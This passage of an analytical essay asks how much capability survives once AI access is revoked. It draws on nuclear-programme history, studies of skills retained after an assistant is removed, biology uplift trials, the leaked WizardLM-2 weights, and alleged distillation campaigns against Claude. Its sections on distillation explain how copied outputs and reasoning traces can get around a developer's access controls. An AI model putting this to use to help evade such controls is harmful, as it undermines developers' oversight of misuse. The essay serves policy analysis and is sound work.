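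Shen and Xia conclude that the Soviet withdrawal may have slowed China considerably but came far too late to stop it. We can put a rough upper limit on the delay. In their letter of June 1959, the Soviets predicted that China would need at least two more years to produce the nuclear material for a bomb. If that was right, China couldn't have tested one before mid-1961 even with full Soviet help, so the break delayed the test by a little over three years at most. The limit may be higher, because the Soviets had a reason to exaggerate how long the material would take. They were trying to persuade China that withholding the model would do no harm.

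Historians also disagree about how much time the aid had saved. An official Chinese history credits the country's "single-handed efforts", but Ichikawa (2019) questions this view in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, in The Defence Horizon Journal, discusses Soviet claims that the aid saved China at least 15 years, alongside evidence that the aid was only partial. Shen and Xia think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the aid.

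The cut-off also hurt the Soviets politically. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at their embassy, later called the refusal to send the model a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the project and left Moscow without leverage. Shen and Xia think it may have made Mao more determined to have his own weapons.

### Can a country forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi draw on these histories to dispute the common belief that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they called it "largely wrong". They expect textbook physics to survive, but they argue that building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, much as riding a bicycle does. If everybody stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for about two generations, the people with this knowledge would die. Their successors would have to reinvent much of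 it, even if they had all the old documents.

Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of bomb design. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, largely because of practical engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

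MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. The designers said that computer models could not replace their own judgement, which they had developed by working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. Many of them opposed a nuclear test ban and so had a reason to stress what they learned from testing. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

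The third body of evidence is that every later programme to build an atomic bomb seems to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project, even when the country had a design to copy. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, and Pakistan still needed several years to make it work.

This evidence is hard to interpret because nearly all these countries also had to produce their own nuclear material, which may have taken up much of the time. Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory founded in September 1952, didn't have to, because it could use the national stock. Its staff could also read Los Alamos's records if they had the right clearance. Livermore's first two tests failed, and it had no success until March 1955. But it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs, so its failures don't show how hard copying would have been.

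### Fogbank

A clearer case of forgetting became public after the 1995 article. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and needed more when it began refurbishing the warheads two decades later. By then, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, no longer knew how to make the material. The agency had kept few records, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left, according to a March 2009 GAO report quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*. The NNSA spent $69 million on the problem and finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

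Several arms control groups thought people were making too much of this. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the GAO report as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise. The Arms Control Association blamed an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety and poor oversight. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, agreed that the agency had managed production badly and said the concerns about Fogbank had since been resolved. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argued that the agency had only needed to make restarting production a priority. It also pointed out that supporters of new warheads had used the loss of Fogbank as an argument for building them.

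Both explanations are probably true. The NNSA had lost the knowledge, and it made the loss more expensive by failing to carry out its own plan for dealing with the risk. The one-year delay is how far the agency missed its schedule, and rediscovering the process may have taken longer. Still, the agency recovered the knowledge without most of the people who had originally had it.

Los Alamos National Laboratory now works continuously to prevent such losses. In a 2026 magazine, it describes efforts to preserve old records and improve how it teaches weapons work. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) instead treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. In his account, countries would also have to dismantle the institutions and supplies of material that support the weapons.

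### Why learning again is easier

The main reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that rediscovery is faster than first discovery, and they concede much of this. Anyone rebuilding a weapon would already know it was possible. They might also learn relevant skills from civilian nuclear power or other military work, and they might settle for a much cruder weapon than earlier programmes had built.

Hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful than atomic bombs, give some support to this reply. Early American designers seriously doubted that one would work. Four other countries later moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them did it faster than the United States, including China, which took only three years.

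Knowing that something is possible can also persuade a government to pay for it. Many people in France thought only a superpower could build an atomic bomb, until Britain tested one in 1952. The French government committed to a weapons programme two years later.

Tacit knowledge fades when people stop practising. Britain and China lost their teachers, but their scientists kept working on the same problems and became more skilled each year. Nobody cut off the Americans who had made Fogbank, but the knowledge disappeared after they stopped making it. A cut-off will therefore cause forgetting only if it also stops people from practising.

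### What decides how fast a country recovers

A country recovers faster if it has enough trained people to cover the whole job. Britain's Los Alamos veterans, about twenty of them, were a good start, but each knew only part of the work. Written records help fill such gaps, and the British lost time because they had left theirs behind.

Equipment and materials can be a separate obstacle, as China found when nine of its projects shut down. But equipment isn't enough without skill. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought much of what it needed for a bomb from Western companies and collected a lot of published research, yet it still had no bomb after about 15 years of work. Israel had bombed Iraq's main reactor in 1981, and Iraq was also short of skilled people.

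Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a country building nuclear weapons also needs money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. China mobilised several hundred thousand people, which a small group could not do however well it understood the physics.

Continued practice and the knowledge that success is possible are the hardest advantages for a former partner to take away. Britain and China kept both after the cut-off, along with their trained people. The United States and the Soviet Union could still withhold documents, equipment and further teaching, which slowed the work but did not stop it.

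### What an AI model changes

An AI model makes it easier to replace a teacher. After August 1960, a Chinese engineer who didn't understand a Soviet drawing had nobody to ask. An engineer with a model can ask for an explanation, then ask again about any part she didn't follow. The model's developer can block dangerous subjects, much as the Soviet government restricted its specialists' lectures. If the developer cuts her off altogether, she may be able to ask another company's model.

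She may also have better records than the British team did, because she can keep her conversations with the model.

Explanations don't provide materials or practice, however. A model can describe a delicate procedure, but its user still needs the equipment and has to learn from her own failed attempts. Laboratory trials with novices can test this claim. Even ASML's former engineers in Shenzhen needed parts they couldn't easily make. Controls on materials and equipment can therefore keep working after a model has explained everything it can.

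These obstacles may shrink. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that some tacit skills eventually become written procedures or get built into machines. At Los Alamos, teams of people once spent weeks on calculations that a computer can now do automatically. An AI model connected to laboratory equipment might take over some of the manual work that now requires practice.

Much software work has hardly any of these obstacles. The programmer looking for flaws in payroll systems needs only a laptop and a copy of the software, and she can test an idea within minutes. She could keep practising the same evening she lost her account.

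How well the programmer would do without the model depends partly on who did the work while she had it. The British scientists returned from Los Alamos with useful skills because they had spent years solving problems there themselves. If the programmer worked through each of the eleven flaws herself, she may be able to find a twelfth without help, but if she only asked the model for a list, she has the list and may have learned very little about how to find more flaws.

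## What can people still do once an AI assistant is taken away?

To find out what someone like the payroll programmer could still do without AI, researchers can lend people an AI assistant, take it away, and compare their unaided work with that of people who never had one. Most of these experiments have involved students or volunteers doing ordinary tasks. Former users did better than the comparison group in some experiments and worse in others.

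### How to measure what stays

In the most reliable design, researchers randomly choose who gets the assistant, so the two groups start out about equally able. After a period of work or study, they remove the assistant and give everyone the same test. If the former users score higher, the difference is residual capability they gained by learning. If they score lower, they would have learned more by working alone.

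In a staggered rollout, a company introduces an assistant to one team at a time, so researchers can similarly compare workers who already have it with workers who are still waiting. If the software then breaks down for a while, researchers can see how the workers who had it do without it.

Researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use AI because people get better with practice anyway. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had adults solve logic puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. The 75 participants who never asked for AI help placed about two objects correctly per minute at the start of the session and nearly four at the end, about an hour later. If everyone had used AI, researchers could easily have credited it with that improvement.

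People's performance with an assistant is also a poor guide to what they can do without it. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) separates what a person produces with AI from the change in what they can do alone, and argues that we can't infer one from the other. One of Fan's examples is an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Sungu, Ge and colleagues, 2024). Students who used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window did 48% better on maths practice than students without AI, then 17% worse on an exam they took alone.

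Wu and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem. When they used people's mid-session performance to predict their final unaided performance, the predictions were too high for those who had used AI help and too low for those who hadn't.

### Gains that outlasted the assistant

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while a large software company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during text chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%, while the most experienced gained very little.

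When the assistant failed and stopped making suggestions, agents were still more productive than they had been before they got it. The gain was larger for agents who had used the assistant for longer, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely, so they had probably learned from the replies they were sending. But agents got the assistant back after each outage, so we can't tell how much they would remember after months without it.

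In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an imaginary business problem. Participants read an email from their boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some randomly chosen participants could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the task without the assistant.

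With the assistant, less educated participants scored 1.24 standard deviations higher than similar people who worked alone. (A gain of one standard deviation would lift an average person above about 84% of the comparison group.) On the unaided questions, their lead was only 0.17 standard deviations, though the comparison is rough because the two tests were different. More educated participants gained 0.83 standard deviations with the assistant, and their lead afterwards was too small to distinguish from zero. The unaided questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so they tested whether people understood the answer they had sent, but not whether they could solve a new problem.

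In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use AI, and around 70% of those did. Everyone then took a short test unaided and came back about a week later for a longer one that they weren't expecting.

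On the first test, students without AI averaged 56.3%, and those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the comparison group averaged 50% and the lead had shrunk to 3.9 points. In standard deviations the lead fell less, from 0.28 to 0.21, because scores on the second test were less spread out. If AI made no lasting difference, a gap at least as large as the second one would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a lasting gain is only moderate. Some students broke the rules during the first test, but none did during the second. Rule-breaking was more common in the AI group, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains about a fifth of the first gain.

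Practising with AI can also improve people's later unaided writing. In an experiment by Duckworth and co-authors (2025), people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than those who practised alone, by 0.40 standard deviations, even though they put in less effort. Forecasters had expected practising with the tool to harm people's unaided writing.

Law students who used AI early in a legal exercise also did better later, after researchers took it away, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* But according to Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026), the tasks were more structured than much real legal work, and the long-term effects of relying on AI are still unclear.

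### Learning less and giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In all three, people who had used an AI assistant did worse after losing it than people who had worked without one. In the first two experiments, participants solved fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. It was preloaded with the solutions, so they could ask for each answer and copy it. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

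In the first experiment, former users solved 57% of these problems and the comparison group solved 74%. Part of this gap probably arose because Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid being dropped by copying answers. The second experiment is more reliable because it screened participants with an unaided test beforehand. In that experiment, former users solved 71% and the comparison group solved 77%.

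The third experiment used reading questions from SAT practice material. Of the 201 people recruited, 168 remained after exclusions. They answered five questions with or without AI and then three unaided. On the unaided questions, former AI users got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers start to expect every problem to be quick, so working alone feels harder.

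People who care a lot about the result might behave differently. In the fraction experiments, Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so skipping a problem didn't reduce it. Cruces and colleagues rewarded good answers, as did Contractor and Reyes, and neither team found an overall loss. The tasks also differed, so we can't be sure that rewards explain the different results. But some of the loss in the fraction experiments may have been in willingness to try.

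Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025) had the longest delay before testing. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business students to study artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the traditional group got 68.5%, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations. That is a large gap, but the reported statistics imply that only about 85 students took the test. If more of the weaker students dropped out of the traditional group than the ChatGPT group, the true gap would be smaller.

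In a logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the penalty for asking an AI for help. They analysed results from 124 people, who worked alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two groups could ask an AI to reveal where one object belonged, but lost points each time. People asked for help about twice as often when the penalty was smaller.

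All three groups got better at the puzzles. The group without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66, and the group with cheap help by 1.32, though the evidence for a real difference between them is weak. At the end, all three groups were equally accurate, but the people who had had cheap help were slower, averaging 112 seconds per puzzle against 92 for those who had never had AI.

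These people had missed some practice, but they hadn't lost a skill, since they finished the session better at the puzzles than they had started. How we describe their residual capability depends on what they would have done without AI. They had gained nothing extra compared with people who spent the same hour practising alone, but a good deal compared with people who never tried the puzzles. This matters for misuse, because someone with access to a model may begin a project that they would otherwise have thought hopeless. Everything they learn along the way is then residual capability, even if a more patient person would have learned more alone.

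Revoking access works better, though, when people have become dependent on the model. A user who has copied its answers for months may be slower after losing access than if they had never used the model, at least until they catch up on the practice they missed.

### Asking for explanations and asking for answers

Several of these teams also looked at how people had used the AI. Contractor and Reyes read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. They classed 61% of the users as working with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9% as having it do the work. The rest mostly did both.

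Students who had AI do the work submitted essays that graders rated 1.50 standard deviations above the comparison group's. A week later, writing alone, they scored slightly below that group. Those who had asked for explanations were 0.34 standard deviations ahead on the first test and 0.24 ahead on the second. This fits the idea that students retain more when they ask for explanations, but only about half a dozen students, 9% of the AI users, did so.

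Liu and colleagues found something similar with fractions. In their second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the comparison group. Asking for hints seems to have avoided a loss without adding any skill.

In both experiments people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able to begin with. There is a sign of this in Liu and colleagues' results. Participants who had the assistant available but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems. They did much better than the comparison group, even though the two groups had almost the same experience. The non-users were probably stronger or more motivated from the start, although the short initial test hadn't detected it.

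Software engineers show the same pattern. Fan describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish the work significantly faster. Engineers who asked the AI to explain its code did better than those who handed the work over to it, but again the engineers had chosen how to use it.

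Experiments that randomly steer people towards one style of use provide better evidence. Bastani, Sungu and colleagues gave some students a version of GPT-4 that offered teacher-prepared hints and withheld solutions. These students did 127% better in practice sessions than students without AI, but Fan reports no detectable difference between the two groups on the later exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm that the ordinary chat window caused.

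Contractor and Reyes found six experiments of this kind. In four, researchers steered some learners towards doing more of the thinking, and those learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests than other users of the same AI. In the fifth, a tutoring version was no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice made students paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't raise their exam scores.

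Even these experiments can't show why the method works because, as Fan points out, researchers can randomly assign a tool or instructions but not how much someone thinks. One student can copy hints without understanding them, while another can check every line of a full solution. Still, the randomised and observational results mostly agree, and together they make it likely that people keep more skill if they do a substantial part of the work themselves.

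### Novices working on biology

For dangerous skills, researchers have focused on *uplift*, or how much better people do with an AI model than with the other resources available. In February 2026, two teams published large studies of novices in biology, with very different results.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use the internet, either alone or with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks, participants worked independently in a physical laboratory on five tasks that modelled parts of virus production.

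Only nine people completed the three core tasks, 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without. With so few successes, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the work depends on tacit knowledge that people pick up more easily by watching.

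Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based biology tasks. These ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Participants with access to several leading models answered correctly over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. Novices with models also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four question sets with expert results.

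These studies used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. None of them tested what people could do alone after a model was taken away. In the laboratory, participants kept their models for all eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues made their last measurements on the final day.

Ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants alternated between doing computer tasks with models and without them. This came close to a removal test, but its purpose was to control for differences between people. If those ten learned something from the models that helped them on later unaided tasks, it would have raised the scores of the group without AI and made the uplift look smaller than it was. Most of the other 47 participants did only one task each, so there is no data on how they performed after losing a model.

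No later uplift study in biology appears to have retested people without the model either. The existing studies measure how much a model helps a novice who has it. To judge revocation, a developer would also need to know how much of that help would remain a month after closing the novice's account.

On many of the computer tasks, models working alone scored higher than the novices who were using them, and Zhang and colleagues think the novices' answers often contained text that the models had written. The novices seem to have been asking for answers more than learning, so much of the uplift might disappear without the model. In the laboratory, people had to do the physical work themselves, and whatever skill they gained from eight weeks of practice should be easier to keep. The model may have contributed only a little to that skill, but revoking access wouldn't take the skill away.

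### The test that would fill the gap

Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with harmless tasks that need similar skills, again giving models to half the novices at random and letting everyone practise for eight weeks. They would then remove the models and set new tasks the next day, a month later and six months later. The tasks should be new because a former user might remember how to repeat an old one without understanding it. The researchers should also pay people for success, so that nobody gives up just because the work has become tedious.

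They could then calculate the share of the uplift that remained:

share retained = (former users' score − never-users' score) ÷ (current users' score − never-users' score)

For example, suppose novices score 17% with a model and 5% without one, roughly as on Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks. The uplift is then 12 points. If former users score 8% on equally hard questions, they have kept 3 of those points, or a quarter of the uplift. If they score 5%, they have kept none of it. If they score 4%, the share kept is negative, because they did worse than people who never had the model.

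At each test, the researchers could also let half the former users, again chosen at random, consult their saved notes and conversations. Comparing the two halves' results would show how much the files help. Another group could use a weaker, publicly available model to measure how well a substitute makes up for the loss.

Each extra group makes the trial bigger and more expensive. Only nine people finished the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, so a retest that counted finished projects would have revealed almost nothing. Researchers would do better to record how many steps each person completed. They could also start with computer tasks, which need no laboratory, and test people on software as well as biology.

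### Experienced and determined users

Beginners often gain the most while they have an assistant, but they don't always keep the most once it is taken away. In the Argentine experiment, the less educated participants were the only group with a clear gain afterwards. But Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers by Autor and others (2026) in which senior lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not.

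One possible explanation is that the right answer in the Argentine task was easy to understand once someone had seen it, but a lawyer may need years of experience to see why one way of drafting a patent is better than another. If so, an expert could learn a great deal from a model's answers to a hard technical problem, while a novice could only copy them.

The people in these experiments also had little reason to remember what they had learned. Only 5% of Contractor and Reyes's students looked up anything more about their subject during the week between tests. Someone trying to break into a bank's computers would probably keep practising after losing access, as China's weapons scientists did after the Soviet advisers left, so their skill could grow over a period in which a student would forget. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of AI tutors, concludes that there is still much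 less evidence for learning that lasts and carries over to new problems than there is about short-term results. There appear to be no experiments of this kind on determined experts doing dangerous work.

Average test scores may also miss what matters most to an expert. A skilled attacker might already be able to do 95% of a job and need a model for only one idea. Learning that idea would hardly improve their score on a general hacking test, but it would let them finish the job.

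Long use might also make an expert more dependent. Most of the experiments lasted about an hour or less, while someone with a model at work may hand over a little more of the job every month for years. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Budzyń and others (2025) that raised this concern about doctors who perform colonoscopies, but the study was observational, so it can't prove that AI caused any loss of skill. An expert who had stopped doing the difficult parts of the work would be slower for a while after losing the model, but with practice would probably recover faster than a beginner could learn.

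## How much capability survives in copied weights and in models trained on outputs?

People who lose access to an AI assistant can still do only part of what it helped them do, and some of that ability fades. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights keeps all of its ability for as long as they have a computer that can run it. A company that has trained its own model on the assistant's answers keeps some of the ability, and people disagree about how much.

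No relying party can refuse to run a model on someone's own machine. The computer loads the weights into memory and calculates answers from them, and nothing in the weights records who may use them. A developer can publish the weights with a program that checks for a licence, but whoever has the weights can usually run them with a different program.

### Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a family of language models. Anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, until Microsoft deleted them a few hours later.

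The team had skipped a required safety check. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, after testing whether it would, for example, create violent or disturbing content. The researchers apologised on 16 April. Android Authority reported that they said they had "accidentally missed" the toxicity test because they hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new process.

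By then several people had downloaded the weights, and they re-uploaded them to Hugging Face and GitHub. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could ever remove the model from the internet. Companies that host open models for paying customers also had copies. OctoAI had put WizardLM-2 online just before Microsoft withdrew it, and responded by running its own toxicity tests, which it published in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Another host, DeepInfra, still listed the smallest version in April 2026, two years after the withdrawal.

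Microsoft noticed its mistake within hours and could delete the official copies without asking anyone, but it still failed to revoke access. It is hard to imagine a developer being in a much better position to succeed.

### What withdrawing weights still achieves

Withdrawal makes a model less convenient to use. Someone who hears about the model a month later won't find it on the developer's page, and has to trust that a stranger's copy is complete and hasn't been tampered with. This probably puts off casual users more than determined ones.

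The developer also stops improving the model. WizardLM-2 remains as it was in April 2024, and newer open models have overtaken it, so a business that wants the best available tool will lose interest in it. But if a model could explain a dangerous procedure in 2024, its remaining copies can still explain it today.

The legal risk of hosting copied weights depends on whether they were openly released or stolen. The WizardLM team had released two of its three versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone irrevocable permission to copy and share the files. Companies could therefore keep offering those versions with little legal risk from Microsoft. Stolen weights come with no such permission, so a respectable hosting company would probably refuse them or take them down when the owner complained.

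That matters more for very large models, because few people can run them at home. The smallest WizardLM-2 has about 7 billion weights, which take up roughly 14 gigabytes and fit on a good home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Even at one byte per weight, it needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory, about 175 times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Most users have to rent computers to run it, or pay a company that does. Hosting companies could then refuse to run a withdrawn model, a little like browsers that check certificates. But they would all have to cooperate, including those in countries with no interest in helping, and a state or a large criminal group could buy its own machines.

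### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the *student*, on the answers of another, the *teacher*. A company can use it to gain some of a hosted model's ability without having the weights. Developers also routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

Suppose a company wants a small model that can repair faulty programs. Its engineers first choose the prompts, perhaps 100,000 programs with a bug in each. The student will learn mostly about the kinds of problem in these prompts. The engineers send the programs to the teacher and save its answers. They can then run each repaired program and discard the answers that fail.

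Next they train the student. For each saved answer, they calculate how likely the student would have been to write the same thing, then adjust its weights slightly to make that answer more likely. In mathematical terms, they look for weights θ that minimise

*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *N* is the number of saved answers, *x<sub>i</sub>* is a prompt, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the teacher's answer to it, and *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the student would give that answer. If the student assigns the teacher's next word a 20% probability, that word adds 1.61 to the total. If training raises the probability to 80%, the word adds 0.22.

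Finally, the engineers test the student on programs that were not in the training set. Its performance depends partly on how many answers they collected and how much computing power they had for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. The student may do badly on new problems even if it reproduces the teacher's old answers almost perfectly.

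### Copying a style and copying an ability

Style is the easiest thing to copy. A student model trained on a few thousand of a teacher model's security reports may learn to write confident reports with neat headings and a severity score for each flaw, yet miss the real flaws. Someone who reads a few of its reports may think it's as good as the teacher. A better test uses new problems with answers a computer can check, such as whether a repaired program runs.

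Seeing how the teacher reached its answers helps a student learn to solve new problems. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. If the teacher is fixing a bug, its final answer might be one corrected line of code, while the trace might show that it first tested the date format, ruled that out and then found the fault in the tax calculation. With the trace, the student can learn how to look for other bugs as well as how to fix this one.

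Anthropic trained one student model on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of them, according to a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the first student scored 80.4% and the second 71.8%. So hiding the full traces helps, but how much depends on the student's score before training. If that score was 60%, for example, the full traces added 20.4 points and the summaries added 11.8, more than half as much.

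In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) reports that OpenAI found the same pattern with coding and defensive security tasks. Students trained on exact traces did better than students trained on high-level summaries, even after both had some further *reinforcement learning*. In this method, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores its attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

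Reinforcement learning works only if the student sometimes succeeds. If a student solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 64 attempts will include a success only about 6% of the time, so the student will usually learn nothing from them. If training on the teacher's traces first raises the success rate to one in 20, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises to about 96%. The student can then improve by practice without more help from the teacher.

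The teacher model can also supply training tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals using Claude models to generate the tens of thousands of tasks that reinforcement learning requires, and to grade a student model's answers. A laboratory that loses access to Claude can no longer use it for grading, but it still has the tasks. Its model can keep improving after the cut-off, much as China's weapons scientists did after the Soviet advisers left.

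### The campaigns that Anthropic and the US government describe

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. In February 2026 it accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of holding another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger totals in September.

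| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
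| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |

The September totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times as many as in February. Some of the increase may be due to better detection.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a rival learned. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the conversations for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests this way over one ten-day period. Some of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges may therefore have served customers without being used for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected.

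These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports export controls on chips for China and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. But Anthropic runs the servers and can see the requests. It says it traced the campaigns with high confidence from technical records, and that other companies confirmed some of its findings. It can see much less of how its rivals used the answers in training.

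The NSA, the FBI and CISA, which helps protect American computer networks, went further in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens, or word fragments, from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it.

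The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those facts show that the companies thought the data was worth having, but not how much worse their models would be without it. At least one of the advisory's dates must also be wrong, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025.

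### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most disputed case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026. The agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Moonshot denies this. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, is among those who doubt that distillation explains how good K3 is.

K3 came close to the best American models on general tests. It scored 57 on an index of nine evaluations run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The next best open model scored 51. On the day of the launch, Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Their surprise is weak evidence of copying, because they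 may have underestimated Moonshot.

Fable 5 had little time to make much difference to K3. The public could use it from 9 to 12 June, until the US government's order shut it off, and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days to collect data before it launched K3. It could still have collected a lot in that time. Its 23 million exchanges from May to July average about 250,000 a day, or 4.5 million in 18 days if every one had gone to Fable. A laboratory can also change targets quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

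But engineers need months to plan and train a model with 2.8 trillion weights. They could have used Fable's answers only near the end, when they refine a model that already has most of its general knowledge. Those answers could not have produced the whole model, though they could have improved K3 noticeably, especially on the kinds of tasks where Fable was strongest.

Anthropic's September report also casts some doubt on the agencies' claim. It names Fable as a target only in its account of Zhipu's distillation, and says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of one large batch of requests to Claude's Opus models. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic didn't publish. But if distillation helped K3, older Claude models may well have contributed more than Fable, since the agencies say Moonshot's campaign began by mid-2025.

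Another explanation, from Moonshot, is that changes to K3's design and training made each unit of computing power about 2.5 times as productive as in its previous model. The figure is Moonshot's own, but the company published two of the design changes as research papers before the launch, so outsiders can test them. Copied answers don't reveal the internal design of the model that produced them. K3 also beat every other model, including Fable, on a test of automating office software. That would be surprising if K3 had learned only by imitating Fable, but less so if Moonshot had combined copied data with reinforcement learning.

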